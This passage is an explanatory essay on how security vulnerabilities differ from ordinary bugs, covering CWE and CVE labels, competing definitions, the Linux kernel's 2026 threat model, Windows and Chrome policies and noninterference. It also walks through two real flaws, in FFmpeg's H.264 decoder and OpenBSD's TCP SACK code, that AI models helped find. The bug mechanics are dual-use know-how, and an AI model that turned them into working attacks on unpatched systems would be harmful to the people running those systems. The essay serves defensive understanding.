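# What distinguishes a security vulnerability from an ordinary software bug

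## What do "bug", "vulnerability" and "exploit" mean?

A software bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave differently from what its makers intended. A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do or learn something that the program's security policy doesn't allow them to. The security policy is the set of rules for who may do or learn what through the program. People sometimes write this policy down, but far more often they just assume it. An exploit is an input or a sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability to break the policy.

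Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A spreadsheet that draws its charts in the wrong colour has a bug, but the bug doesn't let anyone do something the security policy forbids. Other mistakes, often no bigger, let a stranger read a company's passwords. Calling a bug a vulnerability matters because a security fix sets off an emergency response, as a software developer complains in *What is a Security Bug?* (2026), while an ordinary bug can usually wait for the next release. People who work with software every day still disagree about which bugs are vulnerabilities.

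### One routine in two settings

In a hypothetical program, a routine reads a number from its input and copies that many bytes from the rest of the input into a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) that holds 16 bytes.

```
char buffer[16];
int length = read_number(input);
copy_bytes(buffer, input, length);
```

The program doesn't compare the length with 16. If the length is 12, the data fits. If it is 40, the first 16 bytes fill the buffer and the other 24 overwrite other data the program was keeping in the memory next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

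In setting A, the input is a settings file that only the program's user can write, and the program runs with only that user's rights. Putting 40 there by accident will probably crash the program. A user who does it on purpose and carefully chooses the bytes that follow might make the program do something its makers never planned, but that user could have done the same thing directly by running a different program.

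In setting B, the input arrives from strangers over a network. A stranger can now crash a service that other people depend on, or perhaps make it run instructions on a machine where the stranger had no rights.

A and B contain the same three lines of code. A security team would usually file A as an ordinary bug but treat B as a vulnerability, quite possibly an urgent one, so the reason for the different treatment must lie outside those lines.

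### Weakness types, catalogue numbers and severity scores

Security specialists keep one public list of types of mistake and another of individual cases. The list of types is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances" could contribute to a vulnerability. The routine above matches CWE-120, the classic buffer overflow, in both settings because a weakness type describes the code, whatever the circumstances.

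Each publicly disclosed vulnerability gets an identifier, made of a year and a number, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, whose code failed to check a length and so read past the end of a buffer. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the organisations that assign these identifiers. Many of these organisations make the affected software themselves. By the usual judgement, setting B would get a CVE identifier and setting A would not.

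The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which pairs CVE entries with CWE types and with severity scores from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends partly on the attacker's position, which the security company Rapid7 (2023) lists as network, adjacent, local or physical. Setting B would count as network. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS measures severity, not risk. Rapid7 adds that the basic score comes much closer to measuring risk once an organisation combines it with information about current threats and its own environment.

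None of these labels can prove that a bug is a vulnerability. A CWE number only identifies the type of mistake, and a CVSS score rates a bug that someone has already judged to be a vulnerability. In *What is a Security Bug?*, a developer describes bug reporters who nonetheless cite a weakness type as proof and then demand a CVE number or a reward.

### Where the definitions disagree

Every serious definition makes setting B a vulnerability. Setting A is the better test, because there the definitions come apart.

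The clearest account of why A might not count is also one of the older ones. Christey and Harris (2009), in *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*, separate the policy that a developer intends from the policy that the code actually implements, and they look for vulnerabilities in the gap. Each actor has a "control sphere", the set of resources and behaviours open to that actor, and a vulnerability lets an actor reach outside it. Their example of a mere weakness is a near twin of the 16-byte routine: a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking for room, which becomes dangerous if an attacker can supply text longer than the destination. In setting A no such attacker exists, so the weakness stays a weakness. (Their theory does leave a loose end. They also treat the size of a buffer as a boundary of its own, so an analyst who looked only at the code could find a trespass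 in A too.)

The CVE Program's definition is similar and has two parts. The first covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, that secrets stay secret, data stays intact and systems stay up). The second covers conditions that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Only the first part fits setting A, since users who crash their own program harm its availability but break no policy. Under a further rule, conditions without a security impact should not count, and the listed impacts are more access for an attacker, less availability of a target, or "another violation of security policy". The word "another" suggests that a crash matters only when it breaks the policy, which would exclude setting A.

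Piessens (2019), in *Software Security*, a chapter of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), starts from the same idea and adds a second. In the first sense, a vulnerability is the underlying cause of a failure to meet a security objective. But Piessens observes that most systems have no precise security objective, so in practice software security often means avoiding known classes of bugs that would break almost any objective if an attacker triggered them. Piessens calls these bugs implementation vulnerabilities, even when they have little to do with the goals of the particular program. The standard example is the buffer overflow. In this second sense, the routine is a vulnerability in setting A as well. This is a sensible way to use the word, because a colleague may later copy the routine from the settings reader into a network server.

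Some definitions are wider still. NIST's glossary lists several incompatible definitions from NIST's own documents, and under one of them a vulnerability is any software mistake that permits or causes unintended behaviour. That describes any bug, so this definition doesn't distinguish between the two. *Towards a "Periodic Table" of Bugs* uses a definition that includes weaknesses somebody could trigger by accident, provided that a security failure could result, so it doesn't require an attacker.

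Under these definitions, a flaw can be a vulnerability even if no one has shown a working exploit, as long as one is possible. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, distinguishes three grades. A vulnerability is a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, and "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has already used it without the system owner's permission. Only evidence of real attacks triggers the manufacturer's duty to send a warning within 24 hours, and the Act set this duty to begin on 11 September 2026.

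Sometimes nobody knows whether a bug can be exploited. The CVE Program tells its numbering organisations to assign an identifier if they still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, so that people have a name for the issue. *What is a Security Bug?*, written by a developer tired of inflated reports, argues instead that reporters should connect the weakness to an actual exploitable vulnerability before they file, because "sometimes a bug is just a bug." The essay makes an exception for crashes from buffer overflows, which it says attackers can exploit in unpredictable ways. Its position on this class of mistake is quite close to Piessens's.

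The definitions also differ over what can be at fault. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024), a formal scheme from NIST, defines a bug as a defect in code or in a specification. A program that follows its specification correctly still has a bug if the specification names an encryption algorithm that doesn't provide the secrecy its designers wanted. Piessens's chapter covers only implementation mistakes. The CVE Program's rules go further than both by allowing a vulnerability to appear without any change to the product, for instance when faster computers make an old cryptographic algorithm breakable. They also direct numbering organisations to count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, even though the code may do exactly what its author meant.

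Bojanova's scheme is the most exact about how a mistake turns into harm. Each weakness is a triple, a cause and an operation that together produce a consequence, and a vulnerability is a chain of weaknesses in which each consequence becomes the next cause. For the 16-byte routine the chain would run roughly like this:

- ⟨missing code, verify⟩ → inconsistent value (nobody checks the length, so 40 gets through)
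- ⟨wrong size, reposition⟩ → overbound pointer (the program's record of where to write moves past the end of the buffer)
- ⟨overbound pointer, write⟩ → buffer overflow

The last link is the "final error", which can lead to a security failure, meaning a violation of a security requirement. Settings A and B share every link, but A has no security requirement for the overflow to violate, and the triples do not record requirements.

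In Bojanova's account, fixing the first bug in the chain resolves the vulnerability, whereas fixes further down usually only mitigate it. Piessens doubts that anyone can locate a vulnerability so precisely, since several different fixes may prevent the same failure. For example, a programmer could add the missing check to the routine or make every caller reject long inputs first. The formal scheme is more useful for tracing causes, but the definitions that refer to a policy are more useful for deciding whether A is a vulnerability, because only they specify what would have to be different for the answer to change.

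### Four judgements

Telling setting A from setting B takes four separate judgements:

1. Is the behaviour wrong?
2. Can an attacker trigger it?
3. What does the attacker gain?
4. Did the security policy forbid that gain?

The first is ordinary programming. Writing 40 bytes into a 16-byte buffer is wrong in both settings, and any competent C programmer can explain why. But even here, surroundings can matter. Bojanova describes code that runs correctly on a 64-bit operating system but overflows a buffer on a 32-bit one, because a calculation there produces a number too large to fit.

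Microsoft's *What makes a bug a security bug?*, an engineer's blog post from 2008, illustrates the second judgement with two code fragments that each write a zero outside a three-element array. In one, the position is fixed in the code, so an attacker controls nothing and the engineer calls it a bug but not a security bug. In the other, the position comes from data the program has just read, and the engineer has no doubt that it is a security bug.

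The third judgement concerns consequences, which in setting B range from a brief crash to full control of the machine. In setting A the answer is "nothing new", which makes the fourth judgement easy, though that judgement is often harder. The same Microsoft post imagines a filesystem that corrupts a file. If the file belongs to the user who was legitimately working on it, this is a bad bug that the programmers must fix. It is a security bug if a user without permission to change somebody else's data can cause the same corruption there.

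Sometimes the rule that a program breaks cannot be found in its code. Piessens gives the example of a social network whose security objective includes letting a user like a given post at most once. A program that accepts a second like does not crash or access the wrong memory, and on another site the same behaviour might be a feature. According to MITRE's glossary, recognising such issues requires knowledge of the particular business, and automatic code analysis may miss them because the code produces no clear error. To judge such a case, a reviewer has to know whom the program protects and from whom (its threat model), and where data passes from less trusted to more trusted components (its trust boundaries).

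### Why the distinction matters for AI

An AI language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Developers who worry about attackers using such models have considered removing hazardous material with a corpus filter, a procedure that drops selected documents or passages from the collection before training starts. For software security, the obvious candidates are exploit write-ups, CVE descriptions, hacking courses and the labelled collections of vulnerabilities that Bojanova hopes people will use to train AI models for defence. But a filter can remove a skill only if the skill depends on text that the filter can distinguish from ordinary programming material, and an everyday bug report that a program crashes when the length exceeds 16 looks like ordinary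 programming material.

The skill of recognising vulnerabilities may or may not depend on text that a filter could separate out. It may require security-specific knowledge of what attackers do, which mistakes they have exploited before, and how they can use a few stray bytes in memory. Programmers don't learn this just by writing programs, so a filter might leave a model that codes well but can't see why setting B is worse than setting A. Alternatively, understanding what a program does on every possible input, together with a common-sense grasp of who should be allowed to do what, may be enough for all four judgements. In that case the knowledge is spread through manuals, bug reports and code of every kind, and a filter thorough enough to remove it would also remove much of the model's ability to program.

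## Who decides what a program must protect?

The 16-byte routine becomes a vulnerability when its input crosses a trust boundary, the line between a less trusted party and a more trusted one. In a post for developers, Microsoft gives examples such as a network service that receives packets from the internet and a word processor that opens a file from a USB drive somebody found in the parking lot.

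A threat model is the wider set of assumptions around a program's trust boundaries, including who the attacker is, what they can already do, and which harms count. A word processor runs the same code whether it opens a file from a drive found in a parking lot or from one in the owner's desk drawer. People decide how much to trust the file, and they sometimes put the boundary where few readers of the code would look for it. Microsoft's post describes enclaves, which are protected regions inside a running program that must treat the program containing them as untrusted. An enclave function that reads a number from its host can look the same as an ordinary function that reads a number from its caller.

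### What the Linux kernel promises

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, shares a computer's hardware among programs and keeps users from accessing each other's data. In May 2026 its developers published a general threat model because many people who reported bugs plainly didn't know what the kernel was supposed to protect. In *Documentation* (2026), the mailing-list thread where the developers worked out the text, Willy Tarreau explained that people were using automated tools to find bugs in random parts of the kernel and reporting them as security problems, although most were regular bugs. Jonathan Corbet, who passed the finished text on to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wanted it published quickly because he thought some bug reporters might read it, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026).

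Reporting an ordinary bug as a security vulnerability does some harm, because security reports go to a small private group that is more likely to miss a legitimate use of the code or to test a fix too little. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* therefore reserves the private list for urgent, easily exploited bugs that give an attacker a capability they should not have on a correctly configured production system. It also requires a way to reproduce the problem, on the reasoning that a bug can't be exploited if nobody can reproduce it.

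*The Linux Kernel threat model*, a companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, sets out what the kernel guarantees by default. Ordinary users can keep their files, memory, running processes and communications private from other ordinary users. Users without special privileges can't change the kernel's configuration or memory, give themselves new powers, or take the system down. Linux divides the administrator's power into capabilities, so a user may be allowed to reconfigure the network, for example, without having the administrator's other powers. A bug that lets somebody break one of these guarantees is a security breach, while a bug that helps attackers only after they have broken another guarantee is a mere weakness.

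The list of exclusions is much longer than the list of guarantees. Actions by the root user don't count as vulnerabilities, even if they crash the kernel, and neither do actions by other users who already have the privileges those actions require. Bugs in experimental features are also excluded, as are attacks that need physical access to the machine, unless the owner has set up defences against such attacks. So are attacks that work only in a perfectly quiet laboratory or cost far more than they could bring in, such as building a fully functional keyboard emulator to retrieve seven uninitialised bytes. The developers still want to hear about these problems where the kernel could do better, but they will handle them like any other bug.

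### Two real bugs outside the line

A file system records where the files on a disk are. When somebody mounts a disk, the kernel reads those records and acts on them. Suppose an attacker prepares a disk image in which one record points far beyond the end of a table, and the kernel follows it and overwrites its own memory. This is a bug, but the kernel's threat model excludes it from vulnerabilities because mounting a disk is a privileged operation and the administrator is responsible for the media.

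File system maintainers have practical reasons for this rule. Ts'o (2021), in *Malicious fs images*, speaking for the maintainers of the ext4 and XFS file systems, called the on-disk format several orders more complex than the interface ordinary programs use to call the kernel, and gave no guarantees about images that malicious tools produce. The XFS developers rejected bug reports from fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of damaged input. But the assumption that an administrator has vetted every disk had weakened long before. Sandeen (2018), in *Bugs involving maliciously crafted file system*, complained that file systems had been designed for decades around one threat model, and then some desktop systems began to mount USB sticks automatically, which lets a drive found in a parking lot reach the kernel without anybody deciding to trust it.

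A second objection involves Linux's lockdown mode, which aims to stop even root from compromising the kernel, so the attacker may be the administrator. According to LWN, a news site about Linux development, the developer Demi Marie Obenour argued that this mode brings malformed images into scope for every file system, since a user might mount one on purpose to take control of the machine. The same faulty driver is therefore an ordinary bug on a server whose administrator chooses the disks, but arguably a vulnerability on a laptop that mounts whatever somebody plugs in.

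Leaked kernel addresses are the other case. The kernel places its code and data at random positions in memory so that an attacker who manages to corrupt memory won't know where to aim, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). Letting an error message print one of those positions is a mistake, but the address alone doesn't let anyone open a file, change a setting or stop the machine, so the leak breaks none of the guarantees. Under the threat model, such leaks are bugs that people must report and fix, but they are not vulnerabilities. The same applies to ways of getting around ASLR or another hardening measure without a demonstrable way to exploit the result.

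This second exclusion seems harder to defend than the first. Attackers combine bugs, and a leak that is useless to them today may make a memory error found next month dangerous. But if every bug that could contribute to an attack counted, almost every kernel bug would qualify, and the private list would be as crowded as before.

### The line moves while the code stands still

The developers have already widened one exclusion. Tarreau's version of 9 May classed "crafted file system images" as "generally" not security bugs and listed fake USB devices separately, among the laboratory conditions. The current version has a broader class, "non-conforming devices and media", and drops the word "generally". If any device or storage medium departs from the specification that its driver follows, the resulting misbehaviour is a regular bug, unless the documentation specifically describes the driver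 as hardened against hostile input. The class now includes devices that report values outside their documented ranges. A change log for Linux kernel documentation's *threat model* (2026) shows only small edits up to 25 May, such as fixing a missing parenthesis, so the wider exclusion came later.

The May version already implied part of the new rule, because it assumed that hardware keeps to its specification. But someone who found a serious crafted-image bug in May could have argued that it was an exception, since the word "generally" allowed for some. The same report now fails unless the driver's documentation guarantees more, even if the driver hasn't changed.

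The trust boundary also differs between parts of the kernel. In a 2023 discussion, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, explained that the kernel treats the configuration header a USB device sends as untrusted but totally trusts the data that follows. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Documentation*, added that USB had a different model from PCI, the standard for connecting components such as graphics cards, and that somebody still needed to write it up.

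Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, also objected to this trust in hardware, pointing out that malicious USB devices are a concern for Chrome OS and that phone-hacking tools like Cellebrite's commonly attack the kernel through the USB port. Tarreau conceded that there could be valid reasons to disagree, but said that the kernel trusts the hardware it runs on and that the document only described the current situation. Kroah-Hartman wanted groups with stricter needs to send patches, and Tarreau suggested that they become co-maintainers. In practice, the people who maintain the code decide what it must protect, and outsiders who want a stricter threat model have to do much of the work.

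In an older dispute, some developers objected to a stricter threat model. In confidential computing, a customer runs a virtual machine on someone else's hardware and wants its memory kept secret even from the hardware's owner, so the threat model includes the host computer and its devices as possible attackers. When Intel engineers submitted fixes for crashes that a misbehaving device could cause, another developer complained that "by applying different threat model" they had invented bugs. An Intel engineer asked whether anyone really considered it correct for a kernel to crash on an unhandled page fault (a failed memory access). The reply was that owners should replace or block a device that doesn't work.

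Bottomley (2023), in *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, thought the engineers should instead ask what a maliciously programmed device could do. Crashes are then only an annoyance, as long as they don't reveal the confidential contents. The risk of a device reading and writing all over memory also mostly stops being a concern, since encryption makes what it reads unintelligible and integrity checks detect what it writes. The remaining danger is a device that returns unexpected data to trick the kernel into revealing secrets. On an ordinary Linux machine, by contrast, a crash that an unprivileged user can cause is a security bug.

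### "This isn't a legal document"

Even a published threat model needs interpretation. The kernel's new one entitles local users to "a fair share" of the machine's resources. In June 2026, Askar Safin took this literally and asked whether a slightly unfair scheduler (the part of the kernel that allots processor time) was therefore a security bug that belonged on the private mailing list. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Documentation*, answered "within reason of course" and asked him to use his best judgement.

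Safin also asked whether it is a security bug if an unprivileged process can crash the system, and Kroah-Hartman wrote that it is. Safin then asked about a process that exhausts the machine's memory, given that Linux sets no limit by default. Kroah-Hartman replied that this was a problem for the distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users. He wrote that a process that even a privileged user can't kill sounded like a bug and that "we can deal with it that way". He reminded Safin that "this isn't a legal document" and offered to take hard cases one at a time.

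Safin's interpretation of "fair share" was linguistically reasonable, but it would have sent scheduling complaints to the emergency list. To reject it, a reader needs to know roughly why the list exists and what users expect from an operating system. That information isn't in the text, though a sensible outsider could probably guess most of it.

### Windows and Chrome draw other lines

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria* for Windows begin with two questions about any reported vulnerability: does it violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and is it severe enough to meet the bar for a fix? The answer to the first depends on which boundaries Microsoft recognises. Microsoft does not recognise one between an administrator and the Windows kernel, as Gabriel Landau of the security company Elastic notes, because it regards administrators as part of the trusted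 core of the system. Landau finds this hard to reconcile with Microsoft's efforts to defend the kernel against administrators, for instance with a blocklist of vulnerable drivers.

Microsoft's severity guidance treats exploitable memory corruption as a security problem if logged-in users who aren't administrators can reach the code. If only administrators can reach it, the bug is "by definition" not a security concern but a reliability issue. Microsoft's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019) describes a report whose demonstration needed administrator rights and so didn't show a security problem. The engineers studied the code and found no way to attack it without those rights, but they weren't confident that none existed, so they fixed it anyway.

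Chrome's developers have to decide how much of the surrounding computer to distrust. According to Chromium's *security faq*, an attacker who already has direct access to someone's machine and loads a malicious extension is outside the threat model, but a way to add the extension without that access would be a security bug. The Chrome DevTools policy excludes certain denial-of-service problems in Chrome's built-in developer tools from the threat model. An operating system shared by many users could hardly do the same.

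Chrome's developers have also changed which threats they count, sometimes by adding new ones. In August 2019 they changed an answer in Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* to include fingerprinting, the practice of recognising a user by the peculiarities of their browser, in the threat model. A larger revision followed the discovery that attackers could exploit the way existing processors work, in a class of attack called Spectre. In *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, awhalley, creis and colleagues reconsidered both the threat model and the defences for the processes that display web pages.

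### The view that security bugs are just bugs

Torvalds has long doubted that separating security bugs from other bugs is worth much. In *Linux 2.6.25.10*, Torvalds (2008) responded to an accusation that kernel developers hid the security impact of their fixes by saying that security bugs were just "normal bugs". He didn't believe in embargoes (agreements to keep a flaw secret until a set date), wanted to fix things as soon as possible, and saw little point in a special announcement once a fix was out. In a further message, he argued that the "security circus" made heroes of people who found spectacular holes, although boring bugs mattered far more because there were far more of them.

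By 2017 the argument had become more specific. Kernel developers were adding hardening code that stopped a program when it made a suspicious memory access, and Torvalds (2017), in *usercopy whitelisting for v4.15-rc1*, told them to repeat the mantra "security problems are just bugs". A calmer message from Torvalds four days later gave the reasons. A security specialist who has blocked the bad access thinks the job is done. For the developer it has only started, because the access was a symptom and the underlying bug is still there. The user almost never faced an attack in the first place and now has a program that no longer works. New hardening should therefore begin by only reporting what it finds, and should stop programs only after real users have run it for months. (Torvalds supported several layers of defence in principle.)

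During the 2008 argument, Thornton (2008) replied in *Linux 2.6.25.10* that when a system crashes spectacularly, people notice and somebody tries to fix it. A security hole is usually invisible in normal operation until a hacker uses it to steal thousands of people's credit card details. Thornton granted that silent data corruption was just as nasty and wanted clear descriptions of that too. Frantzen (2008), writing in *Linus* from the perspective of network defenders, argued that security staff have to respond to security bugs, and that if developers fix them silently, perhaps only the adversary will find out.

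Thornton and Frantzen have the stronger argument about announcements, because how often a bug causes trouble by accident is a poor guide to how often it will cause trouble once somebody is looking for it. Torvalds's position is stronger on repair, since the faulty code needs the same correction whoever might have exploited it. Tarreau made a similar point in the 2026 discussion with Obenour, saying that bugs treated as regular ones tend to get fixed faster and that patches written in private rarely hold up when the maintainer reviews them. All of these points are consistent with the view that some bugs break a security policy and others don't.

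The slogan now supports a policy of announcing many possible vulnerabilities. Since February 2024 the kernel project has assigned its own CVE numbers, and Jones (2024), in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, described how a three-person team does it. The team can't rate how bad each bug is, because people configure and use the kernel in so many ways that a flaw nobody can reach on one platform may be trivial to exploit on another. Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* gives the same reason: "we do not know your use case". Even a low-risk flaw might also serve as a step in a longer attack. So the team assumes that "security bugs are just bugs" and gives a number to any fix with possible security consequences. Between two releases, it assigned 863 numbers for 16,514 changes, about 5%.

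The kernel project applies a narrow standard to what belongs on its private mailing list, because a false alarm there takes up the time of a few busy people. Its standard for assigning CVE numbers is broader, since the team would rather list too many fixes than have users assume that an unlisted fix doesn't matter. Jones counts data leaks among the things to look for, so a fix for a minor leak could plausibly get a CVE number even though the bug didn't belong on the private list.

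### Some promises take two runs to check

A promise to keep data private is difficult for a different reason. With a buffer overflow, one run can settle the matter: the program wrote a seventeenth byte into a 16-byte buffer, and a checking tool can stop it right there. A leaked secret may leave no such mark on any single run. Consider a hypothetical program at a bank:

```
balance = read_secret_balance()
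fee = 2 if balance > 1000 else 1
print(fee)
```

The balance is secret, but a stranger can see what the program prints. It prints 1 when the balance is 500 and 2 when the balance is 5,000, so the stranger can learn which side of 1,000 the balance is on. This leak can be detected only by comparing runs with different balances, because a single run that prints 2 looks the same as a run of a program that always prints 2 and leaks nothing.

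The property that this program lacks is called noninterference. Let P(s, p) stand for everything an observer can see when a program P runs with secret input s and public input p, and assume that the program involves no chance. P satisfies noninterference if

P(s₁, p) = P(s₂, p) for every public input p and every two secrets s₁ and s₂.

This means that changing only the secret never changes what the observer sees. Disproving it takes two runs, as in the example of the two balances.

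To apply the definition, someone must first specify which inputs are secret and what the observer can see. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* mentions an attack that could use the time an operation took to reveal which Android apps a user had installed. The developers responded by making that time partly random. An observer without a clock might have seen no difference, whichever apps were installed.

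Most programs also cannot satisfy strict noninterference. A login page that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one, and this is normally acceptable. The leaked kernel address violates noninterference if the kernel's random memory layout counts as a secret, because the printed address changes when the layout changes at restart. The kernel's developers want to keep the layout hidden, but they still decided that revealing it is not a vulnerability. A policy has to specify which disclosures are acceptable, and two programs with identical leaks can have different policies.

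### What the code shows and what somebody has to explain

A reader can infer much of a program's threat model from its code. If the kernel checks for a capability before it mounts a disk, its developers evidently consider mounting a privileged operation. The kernel also uses special functions to copy data in from ordinary programs, and these clearly mark one of its main trust boundaries. Developers sometimes use comments to name the party that a routine doesn't trust. A reader can also notice a missing check if nine similar operations check permissions and the tenth doesn't.

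A program's code shows the security policy that its programmers implemented, but it reveals less about the policy they intended and little about the harms they chose to accept. A reviewer can't tell from a USB driver's code, for instance, whether its maintainers expect devices to send deliberately false data. Whether a crash counts as a vulnerability depends on who causes it and what the system is for. Attacks by Windows administrators, for example, fall outside Microsoft's threat model because Microsoft chose to exclude them.

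Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access, has had a threat model since its first submission, but it was scattered across cover letters, commit messages and mailing-list threads. According to the patch discussed in Noack (2026), in *landlock*, this led to a stream of invalid reports. For example, some reporters understood the mechanism but wrongly saw a bypass when a restricted program used credentials that it had legitimately inherited.

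The Linux CVE workgroup (2025), which drew interest from Google, Microsoft, Red Hat and others, proposed sharing one basic analysis of each kernel CVE that doesn't depend on any threat model, so that each company could apply its own. The kernel developers have also documented their own threat model, and Tarreau's first complete version was 236 lines long. *Security bugs* says that many AI-generated reports show no understanding of this threat model and invent theoretical consequences. It suggests having the AI tool read the document before assessing a bug's impact.

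## How does an attacker's control of the input change a bug?

Once developers have decided whom a program should distrust, they have to consider whether those people could trigger a bug deliberately, as well as whether users will trigger it by accident. Suppose a program crashes when its input contains one particular 64-bit number. A tester can be almost certain that users won't run into the crash, because a machine trying a million random numbers a second would need about 585,000 years, on average, to hit the right one. An attacker who has read the code can find the number and send it on the first try.

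The tester asks how likely bad inputs are, but the attacker only needs one to exist. Fuzzers try inputs well beyond what ordinary users send, but still only a sample of what is possible, so they too can miss a crash that depends on one exact value.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe two flaws of this kind that had survived for many years in heavily reviewed code. They found both with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from their company, Anthropic, and the maintainers have since fixed them.

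### A video frame with 65,536 slices

FFmpeg is a library for decoding video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. One of the formats it decodes, H.264, divides each frame into slices and each slice into macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the edges between macroblocks, the decoder sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring macroblock, but only if the neighbour belongs to the same slice. The decoder therefore keeps a table that records the slice number for every position in the frame.

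The table's entries are 16 bits wide, so they can hold the numbers 0 to 65,535. The decoder first fills the table with 65,535, a sentinel (reserved value) meaning "no slice owns this position yet". But the counter that numbers the slices is 32 bits wide and has no upper limit.

Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never comes near the reserved value. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535, which is also the value in the table's padding. When the decoder checks whether a macroblock in that slice has a left neighbour in the same slice, it may find a match in the padding. It then uses a neighbour that doesn't exist, writes outside its valid memory, and crashes.

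The sentinel dates from 2003, but according to Carlini and colleagues it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a programmer refactored the code. Refactoring is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. This time it did change the behaviour, but nobody watching ordinary videos would have noticed. Human reviewers and fuzzers then missed the flaw for 16 years. It isn't critical, since it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

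The widths of the two numbers, the missing limit and the clash at 65,535 are facts about the program itself, and a bug report could describe them without mentioning an attacker. The attacker matters because video files often come from strangers, who may build a frame that no camera or editing program would produce.

In *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice_table sentinel collision*, a researcher describes finding the collision again from the compiled program, without the source code. A tool extracted facts about the program, such as which values it stored in 16 bits and which of them it checked against a limit, and a language model reasoned over those facts. The researcher rated the resulting collision only "plausible-unverified", because code elsewhere might have limited the number of slices. The analysis also placed the likely damage in a different part of the decoder. This suggests that program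 facts are enough to find such a bug, but the evidence is weakened because the researcher already knew about the bug, named likely kinds of memory error in the prompt, and improved the tool's rules after a first run failed to connect the facts.

### A number that is both before and after

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. Its flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data in order. TCP numbers the data it sends, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets the receiver also acknowledge data that arrived after a missing part. OpenBSD's kernel keeps a list of these missing parts, or holes. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the other computer has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, bytes 11 to 14.

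When an acknowledgement arrives, the kernel goes through the list, shrinks or deletes the holes that the acknowledged range covers, and adds a hole at the end if the range reveals a new gap. The old code checked that the end of the range was plausible but didn't check the start. This first bug was normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.

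The second bug was an assumption that the list would still have a last hole to attach a new one to. If a single range deleted the only hole and also required adding a new one, the kernel would write through a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) and crash. That looked impossible because the range had to start at or before the hole's start to delete it, but after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the hole, to add another.

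But sequence numbers have only 32 bits and wrap round to zero, so "before" and "after" need a special definition. OpenBSD subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign of the result. This works as long as the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, which is half the full range.

The failure is easier to follow with 4-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15. Any difference from 8 to 15 counts as negative, so 9 stands for −7. If the hole starts at 3 and the highest acknowledged byte is 5, a range that starts at 12 counts as before 3, because 12 − 3 = 9, or −7. It also counts as after 5, because 5 − 12 = −7. Both conditions hold, so the kernel deletes the only hole and then tries to attach a new one when there is no hole left to attach it to. A check on the start of the range would have rejected the 12.

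The patch from OpenBSD (2026) fixes both bugs. The kernel now skips any range that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte, and it checks that a last hole exists before attaching another. A programmer had written in a comment beside the second check that the pointer was "not NULL", which was true on every connection where the sender wasn't malicious.

The arithmetic, the missing check and the null pointer in the OpenBSD bug are again matters of program semantics. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, from the security company AISLE, describes giving the relevant code to small, cheap models, one of which recovered the core chain of the bug. Somebody had already picked out the right code, which is a large part of the work. An adversary matters here because the computer at the other end may send deliberately false data. A working TCP program would not normally acknowledge data two billion bytes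 away from anything it has received, but an attacker can send such an acknowledgment.

Anthropic presented the flaw as a vulnerability that let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, Plura thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice and notes that OpenBSD labelled the patch a "reliability fix". OpenBSD seems to use that label routinely for crashes. It has also applied it to a null-pointer error that a malicious server can cause, and even to a patch for three denial-of-service bugs with CVE numbers.

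A worst-case input can do harm without causing a memory error. OpenBSD (2019) had already patched the SACK code because an attacker could create long chains of holes and temporarily slow the system down. The kernel may have handled each hole correctly, and ordinary connections produced too few holes for the processing time to matter.

### For some input, whatever the rest

Researchers have tried to define attacker control precisely enough for a tool to check it. The simplest method is taint analysis, in which a tool tags data that comes from outside the program and tags the result of every instruction that uses tagged data. If a tagged value is used in a sensitive operation, such as to set the length of a copy, the tool can raise an alarm.

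A tag does not prove that an attacker controls a value. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, give the example of an input x that has passed two checks, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. It still has its tag, but its value can only be 0, so the attacker cannot choose it. By their account, the absence of a tag does rule out control.

Girol, Farinier and Bardin (2022), in *Introducing robust reachability*, ask for more than a connection between the input and the bug. They divide everything that affects a program into a, the inputs the attacker controls, and x, the inputs the attacker doesn't control, such as random numbers, the time and whatever happens to be in memory. Writing ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", a bug is reachable in the ordinary sense if

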